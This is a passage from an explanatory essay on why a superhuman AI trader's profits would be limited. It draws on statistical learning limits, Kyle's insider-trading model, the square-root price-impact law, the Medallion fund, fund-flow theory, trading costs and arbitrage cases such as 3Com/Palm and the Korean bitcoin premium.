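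If she picks every share whose average return is at least about two standard errors from zero, she finds roughly 50 of the 100 real alphas, but also about 45 of the other 900 shares, which look equally good or bad by luck. The largest estimates are especially likely to contain luck, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. The best use of the data is to shrink every estimate towards zero, by an amount that depends on how the estimates for all the shares are distributed, and to keep small positions in shares with weak signals, because many weak signals together contain some information. This is the method that achieves 17%.

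More years of data would help, but slowly. In this example, the limit almost disappears if each alpha alone gives a Sharpe ratio above 2.74, because 20 years of data are then enough to make the alphas obvious. If each gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.44, the trader would need nearly 800 years of data to see them as clearly, and the alphas would have to stay the same throughout.

Da and colleagues then estimated both ratios for American shares, using monthly returns from 1965 to 2020. After allowing for 11 industry groups and 16 characteristics commonly used to predict returns, they found that only 7.58% of the estimated alphas were more than two standard errors from zero, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The best feasible portfolios had Sharpe ratios below 0.7, while the infeasible ratio averaged more than 4.8 and reached 16 in some periods. If returns follow a normal distribution, a trader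 with a ratio of 0.7 earns less than the riskless rate in about one year in four, and a trader with a ratio of 4.8 does so about once in a million years.

The infeasible ratio is itself an estimate, and it has changed a good deal. In an earlier version of the paper, Da, Nagel and Xiu (2023) put it above 2.5 on average and the feasible ratio at about 0.5. Chicago Booth Review's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?* (2023) puts them at 3 and 0.5. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but in both versions the trader who must learn gets only a small fraction of what perfect knowledge would bring. In the same article, Xiu compares traders to people looking for single dollar bills scattered over a wide area, many of which turn out to be counterfeit, rather than for a $100 bill on the sidewalk.

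This result weakens the premise that a smarter agent will keep finding mispricings that its rivals miss. There may be many mispricings that no one can identify from past returns. In a discussion of the paper, Zeng (2023) compares it with a 2021 model by Ian Martin and Stefan Nagel, in which investors never fully learn what determines companies' cash flows. The investors' errors leave patterns that a researcher can find in the data afterwards but that do not predict returns in new data.

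However, the limit applies only to the data a trader uses. An agent that reads a company's contracts may learn things about its alpha that it could not learn from any record of returns. Da and colleagues partly address this by repeating their analysis on 1,273 portfolios formed by sorting shares on published characteristics, many of which come from company accounts. The feasible ratios were again below 0.7, against infeasible ratios of 5 to 20. But these characteristics are simple measures, and a very capable reader could extract much more from the same accounts.

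Da and colleagues also exclude high-frequency traders and anyone else who replaces much of a portfolio every day. They mention a deep learning strategy by Guijarro-Ordonez and colleagues that achieved a sizable Sharpe ratio from price reversals over days and weeks. Short-lived patterns repeat more often, so a trader can learn them from fewer years of data. However, the theoretical limit ignores trading costs, which would reduce the Sharpe ratio a trader could achieve in practice.

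### How closely learning agents approach the best result

A learning agent may also miss information that is in its data. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) measured this failure in a simulated market based on ten American companies, including IBM and Coca-Cola. Their AI traders used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In each period, a trader divided its wealth between one company's shares and a riskless asset, and its purchases pushed up the share price.

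Gufler and colleagues compared these traders with a rational benchmark, an imaginary trader who sees the same public information but also knows exactly how prices form. Simulated returns were partly predictable because company characteristics and investor demand tended to drift back towards their averages. The AI traders had to learn this from 9,700 simulated periods, which they went through five times. If a period is a quarter, as in the holdings data behind the model, the periods cover more than 2,400 years, all under the same rules.

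| AI traders | Their combined wealth, relative to the company's market value | Benchmark return per period | AI return per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | about 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | about −1.8% |

A single small trader came fairly close to the benchmark and learned to buy more when the public signals predicted higher returns. But its decisions were erratic. When Gufler and colleagues changed its inputs without changing the forecast for the share, the portion of its wealth it invested still varied, with a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points.

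Such errors cost more when a trader is large, because its own orders affect the price. With five traders who together held 10% of the company's market value, the gap was about 3 percentage points, and the AI traders would have done better to hold only the riskless asset. About 1 point arose because the traders experimented at the same time during training, which added noise to the prices the others were learning from. The traders lost another 2.9 points because they failed to learn the best response to the others' final strategies. AI opponents also left more predictable returns for others to take, which offset about 0.9 points of these losses.

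A better learner could probably close much of this gap, unlike the one that Da and colleagues found. The traders used a learning algorithm from 2015 with two hidden layers of 400 and 300 artificial neurons, and they had far more data than any real trader will have.

One of the experiment's tests did depend on knowledge the AI traders lacked. Gufler and colleagues briefly increased the supply of a share, which lowered its price for one period. The benchmark trader knew that the increase was temporary and bought heavily. The AI traders bought much less because they responded as they would to a fall in investor demand, which in their experience reversed only partly. Both causes lowered the price, so the AI traders could not tell from the price alone which one was at work.

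### Trading against people who know more

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which human traders have private information and AI traders do not. They repeatedly trade an asset whose value is different each time. Each human receives a private signal equal to the true value plus random error. The AI traders see only the market price, and they use Q-learning to learn from their past profits how much to buy or sell at each price. Noise traders place random orders, so the price reveals the value only imperfectly.

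Some of the human traders are "cursed", meaning that they use their own signals correctly but ignore what prices reveal about other people's signals. The rest reason about how others trade. A level-1 trader assumes that the others in this second group behave like cursed traders, a level-2 trader assumes that they are at level 1, and so on. A trader at an infinitely high level is fully rational.

Dou and colleagues prove that the AI traders eventually learn the best possible strategy for someone who sees only prices. Fully rational human traders still always earn more. They can learn from both prices and their own private signals. They also anticipate how the AI will interpret prices, so they trade less aggressively to reveal less.

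The AI can beat cursed traders only under narrow conditions. There must be little noise trading, since otherwise the price is a poor guide to value. The private signals must also be moderately precise. Very precise signals give the cursed traders better information than the AI can learn from the price, while very imprecise signals add little information to the price.

Dou and colleagues give an example in which 30% of traders are cursed, 30% are fully rational and 40% are AI systems, and the asset's value has a standard deviation of 1. With these numbers, their theorems imply that cursed traders always win if the standard deviation of noise traders' orders is above 0.3. If it is below 0.15, the AI wins for some middle range of signal quality. Crowding among the AI traders reduces their profits further.

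Dou and colleagues assume that the AI has no private signals, in order to separate skill in learning from advantages in information. This assumption makes their main theorem much less surprising, because when two traders both reason perfectly, the one with more information earns more. The theorem does not show that people will out-earn AI systems in real markets, where an AI might have better data than most people and no human trader is fully rational. The assumption that people can anticipate the AI is also open to doubt. In Brunnermeier's extreme scenario, they cannot, although the AI anticipates them.

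The same assumption makes the model useful for judging the claim that trading profit depends only on intelligence. The model's AI traders make the best possible use of what they can see, so more intelligence could not improve their results. They would earn more only if they had signals of their own, which they might get by buying data, finding traces of other people's secrets, or running experiments.

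## Where trading profit comes from and why it stops growing with size

With better signals, the AI traders in Dou and colleagues' model would earn more, but only by taking money from other traders. Owners of real shares can also gain without anyone else losing, because companies earn profits and grow. But anyone who beats the market does so at the expense of people who do worse than it.

### Why beating the market is a zero-sum game

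*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) proves that active investors as a group earn less than passive investors after costs. Passive investors hold every share in proportion to its market value, and active investors hold anything else. Before costs, passive investors earn the market's return. The market's return is the average return on all the money in it, so active investors as a group must earn the same. After costs they earn less, because research and trading cost more than holding an index fund.

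Suppose all the shares in a market are worth $100 billion, of which passive investors hold $40 billion and active investors $60 billion. Over a year, the market rises by 10%. Passive investors now have $44 billion, which leaves $66 billion for the active investors, also a gain of 10%. If an AI started with $6 billion of the active money and earned 20%, it has $7.2 billion. The other active investors have $58.8 billion, a gain of 8.9%. Compared with holding the market, the AI is $600 million better off and the other active investors are $600 million worse off.

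Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that this proof assumes the market portfolio never changes. Companies issue and buy back shares, and index providers change which companies are in their indexes, so passive investors have to trade too. An active trader who expects a company to join an index can buy its shares early and sell them to index funds at a higher price. Active investors as a group can therefore beat passive ones, and Pedersen argues that they can be worth their fees because they help the economy allocate resources efficiently. By this argument, an AI could also win money from index funds, but each such gain would still come out of someone else's return.

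Some people who lose money have good reasons to trade. An airline, for example, may knowingly pay for protection against a rise in the price of fuel. A trader can rely on these losses for longer than on mistakes, because people have no reason to stop making such trades while they stay cheap.

### How much money there is to win

Hedge funds made a record $543.0 billion for their investors in 2025, according to LCH Investments estimates published in Hedge Fund Alpha. The 20 most successful managers made $115.8 billion of this, or 21%, with 16.6% of the industry's assets. HFR's *Global Hedge Fund Industry Capital Surges Past Historic $5 Trillion Milestone* gives a similar total of $527.0 billion.

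Much of this money probably did not come from other traders. Forbes' *Britanski milijader ispisao povijest hedge fondova* reports that the average hedge fund returned 12.6% in 2025, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned 17.9%. The index is not a fair standard for every fund, because many also hold bonds and short positions, but a gain that only reflects a rising market is not alpha.

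The revenue of specialist trading firms is a better guide to what trading itself can earn. Jane Street, the largest, is a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell and earns the small difference between its two prices. It took in $39.6 billion from trading in 2025, a Wall Street record, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month in a Decade*. Its 2026 trading revenue had already passed that figure by the end of July, despite a loss of about $15 billion that month. Hudson River Trading, another computerized trading firm, had record revenue of $11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026).

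Even these totals include some gains that cost other traders nothing. Bloomberg notes that Jane Street's $39.6 billion for 2025 covers long-term investments as well as trading, so the firm won less than that from other traders. IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* reports that stakes in the AI companies Anthropic and CoreWeave also helped its results in early 2026.

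An account growing at 2% a day would soon outgrow even these sums. It would start its third year with $21.6 billion. In the first 53 trading days of that year, it would make as much as Jane Street's 2025 revenue, and in the first 165, it would make as much as the whole hedge fund industry made in 2025. Other traders would have to lose that money, on top of what they already lose to existing firms.

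Part of trading profit comes from individual investors' losses. The best measurement of these losses is in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009), for which Brad Barber, Yi-Tsung Lee, Yu-Jane Liu and Terrance Odean used the trading records of every investor on Taiwan's stock exchange from 1995 to 1999. Trading lowered individuals' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year, and their total loss equaled 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Only about a third of that loss went to other traders, through badly chosen or badly timed trades. The rest went to brokers and the government in commissions and taxes. Institutions such as investment funds raised their returns by 1.5 percentage points a year.

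Taiwanese individuals traded far more often than people in most countries, so individuals elsewhere probably lose a smaller share of GDP. Still, the study found that money moved steadily from one identifiable group to another for at least five years, and the losing group kept trading.

### What a trader who knows the true value can earn

The accounting shows whose money an AI could win, but not how much. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) calculates the amount for an extremely favorable case, in which only one trader knows exactly what an asset will be worth.

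His simplest model has a single round of trading and three kinds of participants. The informed trader learns the value and chooses an order. Noise traders place orders at random. Market makers see only the total of all these orders, so they cannot tell who is buying. They trade at their best estimate of the value given that total, so they break even on average.

- v is the asset's true value. It follows a normal distribution with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ.
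- u is the noise traders' total order, in shares. It has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σᵤ, and a negative order is a sale.
- x is the informed trader's order.

The solution takes six steps.

1. Suppose the market makers raise the price by a fixed amount, λ, for each share of net buying. The price is then p₀ + λ(x + u).
2. The informed trader does not know u, but its average is zero, so she expects to pay p₀ + λx per share. Her expected profit is x(v − p₀ − λx).
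3. This profit is highest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). She buys just enough to move the expected price halfway to the true value, because beyond that point each extra share costs her more, by raising the price of all the others, than it earns.
4. Call the number of shares she buys for each dollar of mispricing β, so that β = 1/(2λ). The market makers know that she follows this rule. Their best estimate of the value therefore rises by βσᵥ²/(β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²) for each share of net buying, and this must equal λ.
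5. Replacing β with 1/(2λ) in that equation gives λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ).
6. For a given value of v, her expected profit is (v − p₀)²/(4λ). The average of (v − p₀)² is σᵥ², so her average profit is σᵥ²/(4λ), which simplifies to:

**Average profit = ½ × σᵥ × σᵤ**

Suppose a share trades at $50, its value has a standard deviation of $2, and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1 million shares. Each million shares of net buying then raises the price by $1. If the trader learns that the share is worth $53, she buys 1.5 million shares at an expected price of $51.50 and expects to make $2.25 million. If she bought 3 million, she would push the expected price to $53 and expect to make nothing. Over all the values the share might have, her average profit is ½ × $2 × 1 million, or $1 million.

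In the formula, the trader's profit depends only on how uncertain other people were about the value beforehand and how much noise trading there is to hide her orders. The noise traders' average loss is also $1 million, so she takes everything they lose. She already knows the value perfectly, so a more intelligent trader in her place would earn the same $1 million.

Intelligence matters up to that point. By the same derivation, a trader with an imperfect forecast earns an average profit equal to the maximum multiplied by the correlation between her forecast and the true value. In the example, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise her average profit from $300,000 to $600,000. At a correlation of 0.9, she could gain at most another $100,000 by improving her forecast.

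Better timing also raises profit, but only to a degree. Kyle extended the model to many rounds of trading, in which the informed trader spreads out her orders and the price reflects all her information by the end. If trading is continuous and the total amount of noise trading stays the same, her average profit is σᵥ × σᵤ, or $2 million in the example, twice as much as in a single round.

An agent could also trade in many assets at once. If it learned a secret worth $1 million four times a year about each of 5,000 companies, it would make $20 billion a year. This agrees with Mollick's claim that there would be a great deal of money to make in markets, but the income depends on the number of companies and the amount of noise trading, so reinvesting the $20 billion would not increase the income.

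Kyle's formula assumes that the market makers know how well informed the trader is. A company that kept its AI secret, as Mollick imagined, might catch them by surprise. If they thought the company's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.5 with the true value, they would set λ half as high, and a company with perfect knowledge would earn $2 million per round instead of $1 million. But the market makers would lose $1.5 million of this, and would have good reason to revise their prices after a few such rounds.

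### The square-root law

In Kyle's model, an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. In real markets, the first part of a large order has a disproportionate effect. Investors usually split such an order, which researchers call a metaorder, into many small ones and trade them over hours or days. The average effect on the price is close to:

**Price move = k × s × √(Q/V)**

- Q is the size of the metaorder in dollars.
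- V is the value of the share's daily trading.
- s is the share's daily volatility.
- k is a constant, usually near 1.

If k is 1, buying $10 million of a share with daily trading of $1 billion and volatility of 2% raises the price by about 0.2%. Buying $40 million raises it by 0.4%.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested this law on nearly eight years of orders from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on the records of particular hedge funds, which might not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa could follow individual trading accounts, and they treated consecutive orders in the same direction from one account as parts of a metaorder. For every heavily traded share, they then estimated the exponent relating a metaorder's size to its effect on the price. The exponent would be 0.5 if the law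 held exactly.

Across 2,299 estimates, the average power was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When the researchers simulated a market that followed the square root exactly, they got the same average and almost as much variation, so limited data could explain nearly all of the differences between shares. They also rejected two well-known theories that imply the power varies from share to share. Their survey covers only one exchange, but studies of many other markets have found similar results since the 1980s.

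Sato and Kanazawa repeated the test for 1,293 active traders and found an average power of 0.493. The estimates for individual traders were less precise, but again they varied little more than we would expect from limited data alone. These traders followed many different strategies and presumably differed in skill, yet there is no sign that any group departed from the square root. Skill may still affect the constant k.

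Whether a very capable agent could disguise its orders to reduce their impact depends on why orders move prices. In Kyle's model, market makers raise the price because a large buy order might come from someone who knows something, so an order that looked like noise would move the price less. But *The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence from Tokyo that the cause is mechanical. Each small order within a metaorder (a large order split into pieces) follows the square-root law, provided the market has time to absorb it, and its effect then fades in a regular way. If buying raises prices because it uses up the shares on offer, an agent will move the price however well it hides its reasons.

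### The best size for an order

The square-root law makes it possible to calculate how much an edge is worth in dollars. Suppose a trader has an edge of a, and the average cost of her price impact is c × s × √(Q/V) for each dollar she trades. Her expected profit is:

**Profit = aQ − c × s × Q × √(Q/V)**

The first term grows in proportion to the order, while the second grows faster. To find the best order, set the derivative with respect to Q to zero, which gives a = (3/2) × c × s × √(Q/V). Solving for Q gives:

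**Best order: Q = V × (2a/3cs)²**

At this size, price impact uses up two thirds of her edge, so her profit is aQ/3. The results below are for a share with V = $1 billion, s = 2% and c = 1.

| Edge | Best order | Share of a day's trading | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $4.4 million | 0.4% | about $3,000 |
| 0.5% | $28 million | 2.8% | about $46,000 |
| 1% | $111 million | 11% | about $370,000 |
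| 2% | $444 million | 44% | about $3 million |

Profit rises with the cube of the edge, because a better forecast earns more on each dollar and justifies a much larger order. An edge five times as large earns 125 times as much, so even a modest improvement in forecasting can be worth a lot. But profit rises only in proportion to trading volume, and a trader's intelligence does not make other people trade more.

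Having more capital does not raise profit beyond the best order size either. With an edge of 1%, a trader with $111 million to spend on this share makes about $370,000. A trader with $100 billion should still spend only $111 million. If she spends $250 million, price impact uses up her whole edge and she makes nothing, so $250 million is the capacity of the trade.

Profits depend heavily on the constant c. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.842 for the constant k, which describes the whole price move. A trader pays less than the full move on average, because she buys her first shares before the price has risen far. If the price follows the square root while she trades, her average cost is two thirds of the full move, so c would be about 0.56 and her profits about three times those in the table. But the table assumes that the price eventually reaches its true value on its own. If she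 has to sell the shares to collect her profit, her trading costs roughly double and her profit falls to about a quarter.

*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) points out that the formula is reliable only for orders that are a small fraction of trading volume and are executed neither very quickly nor very slowly. An order for 11% of a day's trading is already large, and for one of 44% the formula gives no more than a guess. If the trader's edge lasts long enough, she can bring a large order back within the reliable range by spreading it over ten days. According to the formula, this would not make the order any cheaper. Ten days' trading volume is ten times one day's, which lowers the cost by a factor of √10, but volatility over ten days is higher by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out.

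The formula also gives a rough estimate of what perfect foresight would earn. Suppose an AI knew every evening where each share would close the next day if the AI did not trade. If daily returns are normally distributed and c = 1, its average daily profit in a share would be about 0.24 × s × V. That is $4.7 million for the share in the table, or about $119 billion a year from 100 shares like it. As in Kyle's model, the profit depends on the price's volatility and on how much other people trade.

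No real agent could expect to earn this much this way, because the next day's closing price depends on news that does not exist yet. The estimate is also uncertain because the AI's orders would average 44% of each day's trading, and the formula is unreliable at that share. It still shows that price impact alone would stop a superhuman trader's income from growing indefinitely with the size of its account, though it does not rule out an income several times that of Jane Street.

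### The Medallion fund

The most famous example of highly skilled trading is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm that the mathematician James Simons founded in 1982. The fund trades by computer, using statistical patterns in prices and other data. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, or 39% after fees. It made more than $100 billion in trading profits over that period.

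*Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (Bradford Cornell, 2020) analyzes these figures and notes that the fund had no losing years before fees. Renaissance does not publish its results, so the figures come from Zuckerman's reporting, but if they are even roughly right, luck is not a believable explanation. They are strong evidence that a trader with better analysis can beat the market for decades.

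Medallion's edge on each trade was tiny. Zuckerman reports that Robert Mercer, who helped run Renaissance, told a friend that it was right on about 50.75% of its trades, a smaller edge than that of the gambler with a 51% hit rate. Renaissance profited from this edge by trading very often and borrowing several times the fund's own capital.

Cornell calculates that $100 growing at Medallion's returns before fees would have become $398.7 million in 31 years. At the same rate, $10 million would have become almost $40 trillion, about a quarter of the value of all the world's listed shares at the end of 2025. Nobody received anything like that, because Renaissance paid out the profits to its owners and employees instead of leaving them in the fund. It closed Medallion to new outside investors in 1993 and had bought out nearly all the existing ones by 2005. It held the fund at about $5 billion for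 much of that decade and later at about $10 billion.

If Medallion is kept at $10 billion, an average return of 66% produces an average profit of $6.6 billion a year. The owners probably would not have withdrawn so much money if they had expected it to keep earning 66%. They may also have wanted cash or feared a large loss, so the withdrawals do not prove that the fund had reached its capacity. But the record of the firm's other funds suggests that it had. In 2005, Renaissance opened a fund for outside investors that held shares for longer, and told them the new fund could manage up to $100 billion. Its returns have been much closer to the market's. In 2020 it lost about 19%, while Medallion gained 76%.

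Slower strategies can hold more money because their edge lasts long enough to build large positions gradually. According to Forbes, TCI Fund Management, a London hedge fund that manages $77 billion, made an estimated $18.9 billion for its investors in 2025, the largest gain by any hedge fund in a single year. It did so mainly by owning shares in a few very large companies, such as GE Aerospace and Microsoft.

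TCI returned 27%, about 9 percentage points more than the S&P 500. These figures imply a fund of about $70 billion, so its lead over the index was worth roughly $6.4 billion, about as much as Medallion makes in an average year. But TCI's result is much weaker evidence of skill, because a fund with few holdings can get a result like this from a single lucky choice. Its American portfolio contained only nine companies, and the one that made up more than a quarter of it rose 85% that year.

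### Why skill attracts money until excess returns vanish

Renaissance could send its outside investors away because its owners had all the money Medallion could use. Most skilled managers start with little capital and want investors. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Jonathan Berk and Richard Green worked out what should happen to these managers' returns once investors notice them.

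In their model, managers differ in skill, and everyone gradually learns each manager's skill from her past returns. A manager's trading costs per dollar rise as she invests more money, for instance because larger trades move prices further against her. Investors can move their money freely, and they put it into any fund that they expect to beat an index fund after fees, until the fund has grown so large that they no longer expect it to.

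Suppose investors estimate that a manager can beat the market by 4% a year with a very small sum, and that each $1 billion she trades lowers this by 1 percentage point. With $1 billion, she earns an extra 3%, or $30 million. With $2 billion, she earns an extra 2%, or $40 million. With $3 billion, her extra profit falls back to $30 million, and with $4 billion it is zero. She therefore does best to trade $2 billion and put any further money into an index fund. If she charges a fee of 1%, investors will keep adding money until the fund reaches $4 billion. Her fees are then $40 million, equal to the extra profit, so her investors earn no more than they would from an index fund.

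Suppose she has a good year and investors raise their estimate from 4% to 5%. She can now profitably trade $2.5 billion, which earns an extra 2.5%, or $62.5 million. Money flows in until the fund reaches $6.25 billion, at which point her income has risen by 56% and her investors are once again no better off than in an index fund.

Funds with excellent records rarely continue to beat the market for their investors. Berk and Green used their model to show that this could happen even if many managers were highly skilled and their investors entirely rational, because the managers collect the whole value of their skill in fees. Many economists had previously taken the pattern as evidence that the managers were merely lucky.

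Managers' incomes fit this account. The 25 highest-earning hedge fund managers received more than $36.6 billion in 2025, according to Institutional Investor (2026). Part of this was the return on their own money in their funds, so the figure includes more than what investors pay for skill.

It has been harder to show that an individual fund's returns fall as it grows. The 100 largest hedge funds returned 6.0% in the first half of 2026, against 7.0% for the industry, according to Hedgeweek's *Largest hedge funds lag behind wider industry in H1 2026* (2026). But this is a small difference over six months between funds with different strategies. Ľuboš Pástor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor, in *Scale and Skill in Active Management* (2015), found clearer evidence that a mutual fund's returns fall as the industry grows than that they fall as the fund itself grows. This suggests that a fund's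 capacity depends partly on how much money its competitors are using to trade on the same mispricings.

A company with a superhuman trading AI would be in the same position as Berk and Green's manager. Outside money could help it reach the best size sooner, but could not raise the profit available at that size. In the example, $2 billion of active trading earns an extra $40 million whether the money belongs to the manager or to her investors. Investors in the company's fund would earn only an ordinary return after fees. To share the profits from the AI's skill, they would need to own part of the company itself, like the investors Altman made his promise to.

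## Trading costs, barriers to access and speed

Price impact mainly limits large traders, but other costs apply to every trade, however small. Laws or a shortage of shares can also prevent almost everyone who sees a mispricing from trading on it. Traders can therefore notice an obvious gap between two prices and still be unable to profit from it.

### When a trade pays

To profit from a mispricing, a trader usually has to make a round trip, which means buying a share and later selling it, or short selling it and later buying it back. Besides price impact, she may face four costs:

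- the spread between market makers' buying and selling prices;
- the broker's commission, which she pays on both trades;
- taxes, such as the 0.5% that Britain charges on most purchases of shares;
- for a short sale, the fee for borrowing the shares, which grows with the time she keeps them.

The trade pays only if

**Edge > spread + 2 × commission + tax + borrowing fee × time held + price impact**

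Suppose a trader is certain that a British share will fall by 0.8% within a month compared with similar shares. The spread is 0.10%, the commission is 0.02% on each trade, and she pays 0.5% in tax when she buys the share back. Borrowing the share costs 3% a year, or 0.25% for the month. Her costs total 0.89%, so she would lose 0.09% even with a perfect forecast and no price impact. Britain exempts market makers from the tax, so a market maker with the same forecast and the same other costs would gain 0.41%.

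### Patterns that vanish after costs

These costs weigh most on strategies that trade often, as a recent test of AI models illustrates. In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026) asked four models to research Chinese shares. Each model worked on seven broker reports that described ways to pick shares. Over seven rounds, it proposed hypotheses, wrote programs that scored every share each day, and revised them based on how they would have performed in 2022 and 2023. A fixed rule then selected the best-performing programs that were not too similar to each other. Zhang and colleagues tested this selection on prices from 2024 and 2025, which the models had no access to during their research.

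Zhang and colleagues combined each model's selections into one portfolio, without short selling, to show what the results might be worth. The portfolios replaced an average of 11% to 19% of their holdings each day. The table gives the range across the four models, with a 0.1% cost on each purchase and sale.

| | Before costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|
| Return above the index, per year | 6.6% to 10.1% | −0.5% to 1.7% |
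| That return divided by its volatility | 3.13 to 5.20 | −0.27 to 0.97 |

Before costs, the portfolios consistently beat the index by a wide margin. But a portfolio that replaces 15% of its holdings a day sells 15% of its value and buys the same amount. Over 250 trading days, it trades 75 times its own value, so it loses 7.5% a year if trading costs 0.1%, and 2.25% if trading costs 0.03%. A firm that trades cheaply could therefore profit well from programs that earn almost nothing for anyone else.

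These figures come from backtests, which simulate trading on past prices. The results may be too good, because the models could have learned from their training data which strategies worked in 2024 and 2025. The flat cost of 0.1% also leaves out the price impact of trading a large portfolio. However, the rule for selecting the programs did not account for costs, and a system that aimed for profit after costs would probably have traded less and kept more of its gains.

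Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov studied the same problem for American shares in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and Their Trading Costs* (2016), estimating the costs of 23 published strategies. Most of those that replaced less than half of the portfolio each month remained profitable if the trader took care to limit costs, but few of the faster ones did. The AI portfolios replaced their entire holdings two to four times a month.

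The most effective way to limit costs was to set a stricter standard for buying a share than for keeping it. For example, a trader might buy a share when it enters the top tenth of her ranking and sell it only when it drops out of the top fifth. An intelligent agent could find many such savings, but each trade it skips to save money leaves a forecast unused.

### 3Com and Palm

Traders sometimes cannot profit from a mispricing even when it is far larger than any normal trading cost. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes a famous example. 3Com, an American maker of network equipment, owned Palm, which made handheld computers. On March 2, 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm's shares to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

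A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. Its owner would receive the Palm shares and keep a stake in 3Com's other business, which was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06 a share. Each 3Com share came with 1.525 Palm shares, worth $145, yet cost $81.81. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total.

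In principle, a trader could buy one 3Com share for $81.81, borrow 1.525 Palm shares and sell them for $145. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, she would give hers to the lender. She would keep the $63 difference and a share in the rest of 3Com that could not be worth less than zero. The main risk was that 3Com might cancel the distribution, for instance if the tax authorities did not approve it.

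The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* both wrote about the gap the next day, but it lasted 47 trading days. It closed when 3Com announced it had the tax authorities' approval and set a date for the distribution. On paper, a trader who bought 3Com shares at the end of the first day and shorted Palm shares of equal value would have gained 28% of that value in about ten weeks.

But she needed to borrow Palm shares, and very few were available. Brokers and institutions that controlled much of the stock had agreed not to lend it at first. 3Com had legal and tax reasons not to lend its 95%. Small investors owned many of the other shares, and there was no good way to borrow from them. By the first official count after the sale, short sellers had sold 19.4% of the publicly traded shares, and a month later 44.9%. The figure peaked at 147.6% in July, which was possible because someone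 who buys a borrowed share can lend it again. As more borrowed shares reached the market, the gap narrowed and then disappeared.

Traders could also bet against Palm with options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. But high demand for these bets had already made them expensive. On March 17, when a Palm share cost $55.25, a combination of options with the same payoff in November as a short sale brought in only $39.12, or 29% less. Using option prices instead of Palm's share price, Lamont and Thaler calculated that the rest of 3Com was worth $1.56 a share that day instead of minus $16.26, which left almost none of the obvious profit.

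Greater intelligence would not have helped anyone see this mispricing, since newspaper readers knew about it. It might have helped a trader borrow shares. Lenders and borrowers had to find each other one by one, so she could have started asking earlier or asked more people. She might also have caught the few moments when option prices allowed a profit. Lamont made money trading on some of these, but he and Thaler suspect that a few million dollars of such trades would have removed the opportunity.

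A trader could not have forced the owners of Palm shares to lend them, or created new shares. The total profit available was also limited, because the public held about 26 million Palm shares. If she had borrowed each of them once and sold it at the first day's closing price, she would have made about $1.1 billion by the time the gap closed, even without fees or price impact.

### The Korean bitcoin premium

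*Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets* (Makarov and Schoar, 2019) found that bitcoin cost over 15% more in South Korea than in the United States on average from December 2017 to early February 2018, and 40% more for several days, even though owners can send the digital currency to any country. Journalists called this gap the "Kimchi premium". *Bitcoin Microstructure and the Kimchi Premium* (Choi, Lehar and Stauffer, 2019) used prices from different exchanges and found that the premium peaked at 54% in January 2018 but averaged only 4.73% from January 2016 to February 2018.

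Makarov and Schoar estimated how much a trader could have made from the gap. They matched actual bitcoin sales at low American prices with purchases at high Korean prices made at almost the same time. A trader who bought from those sellers and sold to those buyers from November 2017 to February 2018 would have made about $1.3 billion. Adding similar gaps with Japan and Europe brought the total to about $2 billion.

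To collect this profit, a trader had to buy bitcoins in the United States, send them to a Korean exchange, sell them for won, and convert the won back into dollars. When the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* tested the trade in December 2017, sending the bitcoins took nine hours, during which the price could have dropped sharply.

Getting the money out of Korea was harder. Korean law generally limited residents to sending $50,000 abroad a year. Foreigners needed a Korean bank account and phone number to trade on the exchanges, and Choi and colleagues report that a visitor had almost no chance of getting them. Some traders also feared that their currency purchases would prompt money-laundering inquiries, according to BloombergQuint's *Bitcoin's 43% Arbitrage Trade Is a Lot Tougher Than It Looks*.

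At a premium of 40%, bitcoins that cost about $35,700 in the United States sold for $50,000 in Korea. A resident who sent the full $50,000 abroad would have made about $14,300 a year. Collecting the $1.3 billion this way would have taken about 90,000 residents.

Other prices support the view that limits on moving money kept the gap open. The United States and Europe have almost no such limits between them, and the average difference in their bitcoin prices was close to zero. Makarov and Schoar also compared the price of ethereum, another digital currency, in bitcoins instead of dollars or won. This price differed by only about 3% between the United States and Korea, while the price of bitcoin in ordinary money differed by more than 20%. The law could restrict transfers of won, but it did not stop people from exchanging one digital currency for another. Traders also could not get their profits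 out by buying a different digital currency in Korea, because the others carried practically the same premium.

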